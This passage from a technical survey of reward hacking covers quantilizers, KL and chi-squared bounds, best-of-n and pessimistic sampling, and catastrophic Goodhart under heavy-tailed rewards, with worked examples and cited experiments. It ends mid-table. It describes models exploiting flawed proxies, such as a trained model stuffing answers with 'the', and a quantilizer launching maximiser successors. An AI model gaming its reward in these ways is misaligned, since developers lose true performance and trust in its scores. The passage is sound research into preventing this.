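*Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the three-answer example, the quantilizer at q = 0.2 is the filter described earlier, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Lowering q further to 0.01 raises the average proxy reward to 2 but reduces the average true reward to −10, so a developer who sees only the proxy has no signal to stop at 0.2.

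### Setting q from the accuracy of the proxy

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) objects that designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. He proposes deriving the amount of optimisation from a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data from the same distribution. A developer can get this bound by checking the proxy against held-out examples that people have labelled.

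In the simplest version, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proxy reward is uniformly distributed under P, and held-out data show that it overestimates the true reward by at most c on average. A quantilizer's average proxy reward is 1 − q/2 and its average overestimate is at most c/q, so its average true reward is at least 1 − q/2 − c/q. This bound is highest at q = √(2c). With c = 0.05, the best q is 0.32 and the guaranteed true reward is 0.68, compared with 0.45 for the base model. No one has to choose a tolerated level of harm. A more accurate proxy allows a smaller q, and so stronger optimisation, but dividing q by 10 requires c to be 100 times smaller.

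Gillen's version represents the proxy as a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The generalisation bound limits how improbable the true utility can be under that distribution, averaged over policies drawn from P. He shifts this measure of improbability so that it can't be negative, then applies the 1/q argument. This leaves a set of utility functions that could still be the true one, and the set grows as q shrinks. The system then chooses the distribution over policies whose average utility is highest in the worst case over that set.

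The result is sometimes a quantilizer and sometimes a rule that also discards the very top of the ranking, where the utility estimates are too uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) handles the same problem in best-of-n by leaving the sampling unchanged and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each reward, so unusual responses need a much higher reward to be selected. This works if the penalty is small on typical responses and large on atypical ones, but that is an assumption about the penalty and does not cap Q/P.

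One reader of Gillen's post replied that almost every reasonable regulariser (a term or rule that restrains optimisation) is optimal for some worst-case problem, and gave the KL penalty as an example. The Donsker–Varadhan formula shows why. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the proxy overestimates the true reward, and suppose that exp(Δ/λ) averages at most 1 under P. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r - \Delta] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

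with equality when Δ = λ log(Q/P). The right-hand side is the objective of KL-penalised training, so that training maximises the guaranteed true reward under this assumption about Δ.

The right choice therefore depends on which assumption about the proxy's errors is true. If an output has a base probability of one in a billion, an average overestimate of 0.01 allows the proxy to overrate that output by as much as 10 million. The assumption behind the KL penalty, with λ = 0.1, allows at most 2.1. A KL penalty is therefore the right choice only if there is reason to believe that the proxy is never wildly wrong about rare outputs. Gillen answered that developers can measure the bound his version relies on instead of guessing it. That is an advantage, but the measurement covers only the kinds of outcome that people were able to label.

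### When imitation or full optimisation does better

The 1/q bound assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey drops this assumption by writing true performance as the proxy reward U plus a hidden reward I, where I averages at least −k over human demonstrations. The best guarantee then depends on the range of I.

| Hidden reward I | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
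|---|---|---|
| Never above B | Quantilizer | average U − k/q − (1 − q)B/q |
| Never below −B, no upper limit | Imitation or full optimisation | the larger of (average U of demonstrations − k) and (highest U − B) |
| No limit either way | Imitation | average U of demonstrations − k |

When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, enormous harms and benefits can cancel out and leave a small average. Any policy other than imitation makes some action more common and another less common. In the worst case, the more common action is enormously harmful and the less common one enormously beneficial, so the loss has no limit. According to MIRI, Taylor had shown a version of this problem, in which quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

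If harm cannot exceed B, full optimisation loses at most B, and its higher U may outweigh that loss. Suppose the demonstrations average U = 5 with k = 1, and the highest U is 20. Imitation guarantees 5 − 1 = 4. Optimisation guarantees 20 − B, which is 10 if B is 10 but −80 if B is 100. A quantilizer between these two extremes can never have a better guarantee than both.

Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks with a flawed proxy. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning trained on the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee. The quantilizers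 tested were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated a true quantilizer and the 1/q cap did not strictly apply.

How much a quantilizer helps on average depends on how many of the high-scoring options are bad. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward is wrong in a few states, and find that quantilizing can help when good states far outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt and at least 1,000 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. A quantilizing agent that settles in a random state with an observed reward of at least 0.9 picks a corrupt one at most 1% of the time. A maximiser might settle in a corrupt state permanently. The example assumes the agent can reach any state and stay there, which the researchers say is typically possible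 only in toy problems.

Recent tests on larger models use softer selection among samples, a method closely related to quantilizing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the proxy and true reward disagreed only on the top 5% of responses, a tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with 75 candidate actions per choice. Some soft settings raised safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points from the unsteered model's 43.8%, but no single setting was best for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

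### The objection that a quantilizer is an optimiser with few bits

A more basic objection is that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimiser with a short output. Let P be a distribution over strategies in which a strategy that takes n bits to describe has probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ then does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimiser can generate a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies. A strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, and naming its position takes about n bits. So each system can match the other with a few extra bits. Critics who doubt that restricting an AI's output makes it safe conclude that quantilizing doesn't make it safe either.

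What a quantilizer can achieve at a given q depends on the base distribution P. Suppose people steering a robot by joystick manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 over these human attempts will always make coffee, and it uses only two bits of selection. If P is instead a distribution over random motor commands, almost all of which make the robot twitch on the floor, q would have to be astronomically small to achieve anything.

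The objection is right about the mathematics, since log₂(1/q) is Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, but the bound on expected harm still holds. Two bits of selection can at most quadruple the base distribution's expected harm, whereas 1,000 bits allow a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which guarantees nothing. The objection does expose a gap, because the bound covers only the action that the system returns. It does not cover harm that a powerful search might do by other means while making even a two-bit selection, for example by exploiting the hardware it runs on.

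### Trusted distributions, repeated decisions and successors

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and a language model trained on human text seems to provide such a distribution. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey observes that models such as GPT-3 can be seen as quantilizers of human text, but with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would write the prompt. If that chance is one in a billion, an output can be a billion times as likely as it is in human text generally.

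A developer who uses the tested model as P avoids this problem, because the tests measure its failure rate on the prompts. But the base model must also succeed often enough. If it solves a task with probability s, returning a solution nearly every time requires q to be about s, and the failure rate can then reach ε/s. For a task that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a base failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows failures 10% of the time. In MIRI's example, a system asked to cure cancer would be less likely to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease if P makes that strategy improbable. But an actual cure is improbable under human behaviour too, so a q small enough to find one may also allow the system to spread the disease.

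Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose a system makes two independent choices and quantilizes each with q = 1/8. A pair of choices can then become 64 times as likely, whereas quantilizing over pairs limits the factor to 8. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice, it still rises at most 8-fold. It can rise further when harm comes from a combination of choices, such as several harmless-looking code edits that together open a security hole.

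Gillen suggests quantilizing over whole plans and then sampling the actions one at a time, each conditional on those before it. If this is done exactly, the single cap of 1/q still holds. A reader objected that exact ways of splitting up a plan are rare. Gillen replied that approximate ones might be enough, perhaps with some samples rejected to correct the errors, but he had not yet worked this out.

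A quantilizer can also act by building or launching another system. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's answer is that delegating to a maximiser is itself an action, so a quantilizer will rarely do it if P makes it very improbable. Under the 1/q bound, if the base model launches a maximiser once in a million tasks, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. Gillen would also penalise policies that gain much more power than expected. The bound gives less protection for a coding agent whose normal work includes starting training runs. If the base model starts a reward-maximising run in one task out of 50, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 could start one in every task.

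## When the reward is a flawed proxy: chi-squared bounds on the true reward

A quantilizer limits how much expected harm can grow, but developers optimise a model to make it better, and a higher proxy reward does not prove that the true reward has risen. Whether the true reward has risen depends on how closely the two rewards agree on the base model's outputs and how far the tuned model has moved from those outputs. Bounds based on the chi-squared divergence combine these two factors into a guarantee about the average true reward.

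### A guarantee from the correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the base model's outputs. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal on the behaviour they have in mind, and the assumption formalises this idea. The two rewards can still disagree by any amount on outputs that the base model never produces.

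Measure the gain in each reward in standard deviations of that reward under the base model. If the tuned model produces only outputs that the base model could also produce, then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\;\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)}\right)$$

The original theorem covers whole tasks, using occupancy measures, and for single replies it reduces to this form.

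To prove the theorem, we rescale the proxy reward z and the true reward z* to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model P. The difference z − ρz* then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under P. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for reward gain shows that its average under Q is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). This average equals the proxy gain minus ρ times the true gain, so rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

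The right-hand side always rises with ρ, despite the factor 1/ρ, because the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ². An evaluator who has only a lower limit on ρ can therefore safely use that limit in place of ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ². The multiplier is 0.63 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.27 for ρ = 0.5.

A developer can also train on the bound, by maximising the proxy reward minus σ√(1 − ρ²) times √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base model. The base model's proxy gain and penalty are both zero, so the exact optimum cannot have a lower average true reward than the base model, though it might not have a higher one. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is not positive for any policy.

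### Best-of-n with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose that, for one prompt, the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base model and has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward. Best-of-n then has a proxy gain equal to the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, and a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which Mroueh derives. The last column of the table shows the true gain, assuming that the average true reward rises linearly with the proxy, as it does when the two are jointly normal. All gains are in standard deviations.

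| n | Proxy gain | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 57 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.06 | −0.61 | 2.26 |

The guarantee peaks near n = 9 and falls to zero at about n = 57. At n = 16 it is less than half what the linear relation would give. For large n the proxy gain grows roughly as √(2 log n) and the penalty as √n, so the guarantee eventually vanishes for any ρ below 1. The largest n with a positive guarantee is 5 for ρ = 0.5, 11 for ρ = 0.7 and about 1,070 for ρ = 0.99.

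The bound is cautious mainly because knowing the correlation narrows down the true reward so little, and only slightly because of slack in the proof. At n = 57, a true reward can have a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy and still gain almost nothing. One such reward rises with the proxy up to about the 94th percentile, where it is 1.7 standard deviations above its average. It then falls, and is below average for nearly all of the top 1% of answers, which best-of-57 draws on heavily. An evaluator who knows only the correlation cannot rule this out. At n = 16, the lowest possible true gain at this correlation is 0.70, slightly above the theorem's bound of 0.66.

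An exponential tilt loses the guarantee sooner than best-of-n sampling does. For the same proxy, a tilt with a proxy gain of g has a chi-squared divergence of exp(g²) − 1. Its guarantee vanishes at a gain of 1.65 and a KL divergence of 1.4 nats, whereas best-of-n keeps its guarantee until about n = 57, where the gain is 2.30 and the KL divergence is 3.1 nats.

The theorem is about average true reward, so it does little to limit rare failures. Suppose an evaluator defines the true reward as 0 for a failure and 1 for any other reply, and failures occur once in 10,000 replies. Even a normally distributed proxy that ranks every failure below every other reply then has a correlation of only 0.04 with the true reward. At that correlation, the theorem guarantees no improvement, even for best-of-2. The evaluator still needs a likelihood-ratio cap to limit rare failures.

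### Bounding the proxy's error with the coverage coefficient

A correlation ignores constant errors and differences of scale. A proxy that rates every answer 0.2 too high still has a correlation of 1 with the true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead use the mean squared error of the proxy under the base model. Let η be its square root and let C be the coverage coefficient, 1 + χ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

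$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\,|r - r^*|\,\right] \le \eta\sqrt{C}$$

where r is the proxy reward and r* the true reward. Suppose both lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.05. Best-of-16 has a coverage coefficient of at most 8.26, so the proxy's average error on the selected answers is at most 0.14. If those answers have an average proxy reward of 0.80, their average true reward is at least 0.66. For best-of-256 the limit on the error is 0.57, which is too large to be of much use.

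The two approaches are closely related. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction k of the true reward's variance, then ρ is at least 1 − k. A small change to their proof raises this bound to √(1 − k), so a proxy whose mean squared error is 19% of the variance has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the true reward.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can avoid a loss of this size in every case. This holds even if the method can draw any number of answers from the base model and see their probabilities and proxy rewards. For any such method and any coverage level C* of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a true reward, a proxy with error η and a policy with coverage at most C* whose average true reward exceeds the method's by at least η√C*/4. With η = 0.05 and C* = 16, the shortfall is at least 0.05. More computing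 power does not help, because the method lacks information about the true reward.

### Why best-of-n gets worse past a critical n

To see how close best-of-n comes to this limit, Huang and colleagues compare it with a better policy whose coverage coefficient is C*. When n is large enough relative to C*, and leaving out a constant factor, the shortfall in average true reward is at most

$$\frac{R\,C^*\log(R/\eta^2)}{n} + \eta\sqrt{n}$$

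where R is the maximum reward. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better policy's. The second term rises, because a larger pool is also more likely to contain an answer that the proxy badly overrates. The sum is smallest when n is of the order of (RC*/η)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

At that n, the shortfall is proportional to η^(2/3), whereas the lower limit for all methods is proportional to η. If a developer cuts the proxy's error η eightfold, the best n rises about fourfold and this bound falls about fourfold, but the lower limit falls eightfold. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly, so the weakness is in the method, not only in their analysis. In best-of-n, n controls both how thoroughly the method searches and how far it may deviate. In practice nobody knows the critical n, which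 also varies by prompt.

Best-of-n has a smaller shortfall when the better policy's likelihood-ratio cap is close to its coverage coefficient. The shortfall can then be proportional to η, apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, if every answer is either right or wrong, the policy that samples only right answers, in the base model's proportions, has a cap equal to its coverage coefficient.

In contrast to the rising term, a bound from Aminian and colleagues stays finite however large n becomes. It replaces the mean squared error with the largest error on any output and multiplies this by terms such as 1/√p, where p is the probability that the base model produces a top-scoring output. If p is one in a million, even a maximum error of 0.01 gives a limit above 10, on a scale where no shortfall can exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only when top-scoring outputs are common or the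 proxy is almost perfect on every output.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the amount of search from the amount of deviation. They call it InferenceTimePessimism, after the principle of treating uncertain rewards as if they were low. It aims at the distribution that maximises the average proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty:

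$$Q(y) = P(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(y) - a}{\beta}\right)$$

The threshold a is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Above the threshold, Q/P rises linearly with the reward, whereas in the KL-penalised tilt it rises exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio is at most 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is 11, compared with the earlier figure of about 22,000 for the KL-penalised tilt with λ = 0.1.

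The method draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate a. It then uses *rejection sampling*, drawing fresh answers and accepting each with a probability proportional to Q/P. The user gets the first accepted answer or, if the method accepts none of N fresh answers, one more ordinary draw. The cap of 11 is only approximate because a is an estimate, but the number of fresh draws is still a strict cap.

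A low cap also keeps the search short, because rejection sampling needs roughly as many draws as the largest ratio. Sampling from the KL-penalised tilt this way could take tens of thousands of draws for a single answer.

If β is of the order of η/√C*, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times η√C*. No method can guarantee a smaller shortfall, up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, drawing more answers does not weaken the guarantee. But the right β depends on η and C*, which developers usually don't know.

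In the three-answer example, setting β to about 0.27 gives the chi-squared optimum the same average proxy reward as the tilted model, 0.91. The chi-squared optimum returns the harmful answer 8% of the time, compared with 20% for the tilted model, and its average true reward is 0.90, compared with −0.67. The base model's average true reward is 1.08, so even this milder optimisation lowers the true reward.

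### Results on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with about 20,000 sampled answers to each. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. They compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at the best β they tried, under the same limit on samples. The table covers two of the base models. It gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to each base model and lists the proxy reward models in order of size.

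| Proxy reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest proxy, OASST, heavy selection made both models less accurate than a single draw, and pessimism prevented this. With the strongest proxy, pessimism improved neither model's accuracy and lowered Mistral-7B's by about 10 points. The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at a very large value. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen, and they attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring. Their theory also predicts that best-of-n does well with such scoring.

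Aminian and colleagues found a similar pattern for harmlessness, using a language model as the judge and up to 256 samples. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage.

*Chi-squared preference optimisation* applies the same kind of penalty during training. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. According to Huang and colleagues, it can also match the lower limit on the shortfall, whereas in some cases no choice of λ allows the KL-penalised optimum to do so. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work behind it as primarily theoretical. As with KL-penalised training, the cap on Q/P holds only for the exact optimum.

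### Proxy errors under a KL penalty, and ensembles

Most developers who use a penalty use KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the exact tilt for the true reward with the exact tilt for the proxy, using the same λ. An output that the proxy overrates by Δ gets an extra factor of exp(Δ/λ) in the second tilt, before normalisation. This factor grows quickly as the penalty weakens. An overestimate of 0.5 multiplies the output's weight by about 150 when λ = 0.1 and by about 22,000 when λ = 0.05.

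If both rewards are bounded, they prove that the two tilts differ in average true reward by at most η times the true reward's standard deviation times a constant that depends on λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the cap on the tilt's likelihood ratio implies that the constant can be taken as exp(1/λ)/λ. This is 2.7 for λ = 1, about 15 for λ = 0.5 and about 220,000 for λ = 0.1, so the bound is useful only when the penalty is strong.

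Averaging several reward models makes η smaller. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with k independently drawn reward models, the expected difference between the tilts shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so using four times as many models halves the bound. This result gives a theoretical reason for *ensembling*, which had already reduced reward hacking in experiments.

The proof assumes that, for every output, the models' errors average out to zero. This is a strong assumption, since reward models trained on the same human comparisons can all learn the same mistake, such as overrating long answers. The researchers leave such systematic bias to future work. Suppose each model has an η of 0.10, made up of a shared error of 0.06 and an independent error of 0.08 (0.06² + 0.08² = 0.10²). An ensemble of 16 such models has an η of about 0.063, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.06.

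They also point out that pairwise comparisons, the usual training data, show which of two answers people prefer but not by how much. The error of the learned reward can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the model fits the preferences perfectly.

### Estimating the correlation from human labels

Every bound in this section depends on ρ or η under the base model, and both depend on a true reward that nobody observes directly. A natural way to estimate them is to sample answers from the base model, have people rate them carefully on a numerical scale, and compare the ratings with the proxy's scores. The answers must not be in the reward model's training data, or the measured agreement will be too high.

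The precision of the estimate of ρ depends on the number of labels. With 200 independent labelled answers and an observed correlation of 0.9, the standard method gives 95% confidence that ρ is at least 0.875, provided that both rewards are roughly normal. Using 0.875 instead of 0.9 lowers the best-of-16 guarantee from 0.66 to 0.53 standard deviations.

The evaluator should measure the correlation within prompts. Suppose prompt difficulty accounts for 90% of the variance in both rewards, and the remaining parts are unrelated. The correlation across all answers is 0.9, but best-of-16 chooses among answers to the same prompt, where the proxy carries no information about the true reward, so the true gain is zero. An evaluator who combined the overall correlation with the within-prompt proxy gain of 1.77 would wrongly report a guaranteed gain of 0.66. Subtracting each prompt's average from both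 rewards removes the problem, and it doesn't change the gains because both models answer the same prompts.

Raters also make mistakes. If their errors are random, the observed correlation is too low, which is safe but can weaken the guarantee or remove it. Suppose two raters who judge the same answers have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. A proxy with a true correlation of 0.9 will then show a correlation of only 0.63 with one rater's scores, because random errors multiply it by √0.49. For best-of-16, the guarantee is positive only if ρ is above about 0.755, so the observed 0.63 gives no positive guarantee, although the true 0.9 would. An evaluator can correct for the noise by having several people rate each answer.

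Errors that raters share with the reward model are more dangerous, because they make the observed correlation too high. If the people whose preferences trained the reward model could not tell confident but false answers from true ones, the model may have learned to favour the false ones. More raters of the same kind will not reveal this, but slower and more expert checking of a smaller sample might.

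When the ratio Q/P is known, as it is for best-of-n, an evaluator can use the same labels to estimate the true gain directly, by weighting each labelled answer by its ratio. If the relation is linear and ρ = 0.9, 1,000 labelled answers would give an estimated best-of-16 gain of 1.59 with a standard error of about 0.06, which is far more informative than a guarantee of 0.66. The estimate becomes less precise as n grows, because it depends increasingly on the few labelled answers with the highest proxy scores. The bound is still useful when the evaluator knows how far the model has moved but not which outputs became more likely.

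Neither approach can account for a kind of answer that is missing from the labelled sample. In the three-answer example, the proxy's actual correlation with the true reward is −0.09, because the harmful answer is so bad that it outweighs the other 99% of answers. A sample of 100 labelled answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful one. In that case, the evaluator would see only plain and polished answers, on which the two rewards agree perfectly, and would estimate the correlation as 1.

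## Heavy tails and dependent errors: where the bounds assume too much about the reward

Some of the bounds so far depend on how often the base model's outputs get extreme rewards. The √KL limit on reward gain assumes the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the chi-squared bounds assume its variance is finite. If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a tuned model can have a very high average reward even with almost no KL divergence from the base model.

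### A large reward gain at almost no KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the reward is heavy-tailed under P and has a finite average, then for any positive KL limit, a model Q within that limit can have an arbitrarily high average reward.

To construct Q, choose a high threshold t and let p(t) be the base probability of a reward above it. Raise that probability to c/t, scale down everything else, and keep the base model's proportions within each group. The boosted outputs all have rewards above t, so they add roughly c or more to the average. The ratio Q/P takes only two values, and the divergence satisfies

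$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p(t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence needed for the gain shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, p(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays near c nats, and for a normal distribution it grows in proportion to t.

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1, so its average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. The table shows what happens when Q raises the probability of exceeding t to 10/t.

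| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability | Reward gain | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 15 | 0.0000004 | 10¹¹ |

The gain stays at 15 because the rewards grow as fast as their new probability shrinks. If the new probability is t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, the gain grows without limit as t increases. At t = 10¹², the gain is about 380 and the KL divergence is about 0.00000002 nats.

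A gain of 15 is about 17 standard deviations. A developer who assumed normal tails would infer a divergence of at least 150 nats, but the actual divergence could be 0.0003 nats. The KL penalty also stops working as a limit, because the average of exp(r/λ) under P is infinite for every penalty strength λ. The tilted distribution therefore does not exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

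The theorem applies to language models because choosing the next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over complete texts. If the true reward has light tails, the Donsker–Varadhan formula limits how much it can increase, and that limit shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Nearly all the extra proxy reward is then error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart* because the true reward is no higher than it would be without optimisation.

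Such a model would be hard to recognise. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum post on the same theorem, points out that the model matches the base model nearly all the time. The model in the middle row of the table departs from the base model about once in 100,000 outputs, so a test of 30,000 conversations has a 26% chance of including at least one departure.

The theorem shows that these models exist, but not that training finds them. Best-of-n would need about 1,800 draws, and a KL divergence of about 6.5 nats, to gain 15 on the same reward. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence without limit, in which case the true reward could also rise. They are more worried about training that holds KL near a fixed target. Once the reward is large, making the rare exploits more extreme can raise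 it further without increasing KL, and the model's ordinary quality may fall as training keeps it within the target.

They tested this with PPO on Pythia-1B, using a KL target of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The experiment shows that training can find this kind of exploit, but they built the exploit in and left the rewards unclipped.

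### What chi-squared adds, and what it still needs

In the middle row of the table, the boosted outputs are 10¹³ times as likely as before, but they make up only one in 100,000 of the model's outputs. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 30 for these outputs. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so the same outputs contribute 10⁸. A limit on chi-squared therefore rules this model out. For example, if the limit is 7.26, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-16, no model can gain more than 2.3 on this reward.

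The chi-squared limit works here because the reward's variance is finite. If the reward instead exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5), its average is finite but its variance is infinite. Raising the probability of exceeding 10⁶ to 10⁻⁵ then adds 30 to the average reward with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1. The same gain from rewards above 10¹² requires a divergence of only 0.0001, so a small chi-squared divergence, like a small KL divergence, does not limit the gain in average reward.

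A likelihood-ratio cap of M still works in that case because it limits the reward's average size to M times its base value, which is finite here. The Rényi divergences lie between these cases. A limit on the divergence of order α bounds the gain if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). This follows from Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz.

| What the evaluator limits | What the reward needs for its average to stay limited | Tail t⁻³ | Tail t^(−1.5) |
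|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | A bounded range | No | No |
| KL | Exponential or lighter tails | No | No |
| Rényi divergence of order α | A finite moment of order α/(α − 1) | If α > 1.5 | If α > 3 |
| Chi-squared | A finite variance | Yes | No |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | A finite average | Yes | Yes |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharper result for *sub-Weibull* rewards, whose tail probability is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. The reward is heavy-tailed in the usual sense when θ is below 1. The limit on the gain grows as the Rényi divergence to the power 1/θ, whereas the limit from Hölder's inequality grows exponentially with the divergence. Power laws such as t⁻³ are heavier than any sub-Weibull tail, so the result does not cover them.

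They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward raised to powers of up to 10, which keeps the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes. A stronger reward model served as the gold standard. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties because the researchers used the same penalty weight for every order. A Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than KL, so the higher orders also penalised the same movement more.

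### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which optimising the proxy raises the true reward. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error Δ, and assume that the true reward and Δ are independent and light-tailed under the base model. If the true reward also has no upper limit, its average under the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

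The reason is simple. The tilt multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ), which is now the product of exp(r\*/λ) and exp(Δ/λ). The true reward and the error therefore stay independent, and the true reward has exactly the distribution that it would have if the developer had optimised it directly with the same λ. The error only wastes divergence. If both are normal and the error has four times the variance of the true reward, 80% of the KL divergence comes from selecting for error, but the true reward still rises. (The tilt exists for every λ only if the proxy's tails are lighter than every exponential, as a normal distribution's are.)

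A second pair of theorems replaces the KL penalty with a threshold, keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds t. This is the filter described earlier, and a quantilizer works the same way. If the errors are independent and their tails fall faster than any exponential, the average true reward of the remaining outputs grows without limit as t rises, apart from some irregular cases. If the errors are heavy-tailed, that average eventually returns to the base average, provided that the error's tail is regular and heavier than the true reward's tail by more than a factor of t. With normal distributions, a high proxy reward most likely combines a moderately large true reward with a moderately large error, so it partly reflects real quality. When the error is heavy-tailed, a high proxy reward most likely comes from one enormous error.

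A simulation of best-of-n followed the same pattern. The true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the error had infinite variance, and n ranged from 1 to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, the true reward kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and then declined. With the infinite-variance error, it never rose significantly above its starting point.

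The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds in all these cases. But when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, using a very small q may make that bound much higher without bringing any improvement.

### When the size of the error depends on the quality

Independence is a strong assumption, and relaxing it in a way that looks harmless can make the result fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first version, the error is independent of the true reward and normal with variance 4. The second is the same, except that the error is zero whenever the true reward is below −1 or above 1. The second proxy is more accurate, and its errors still average zero at every level of true reward.

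| Proxy reward above | Average true reward, independent error | Average true reward, error removed at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
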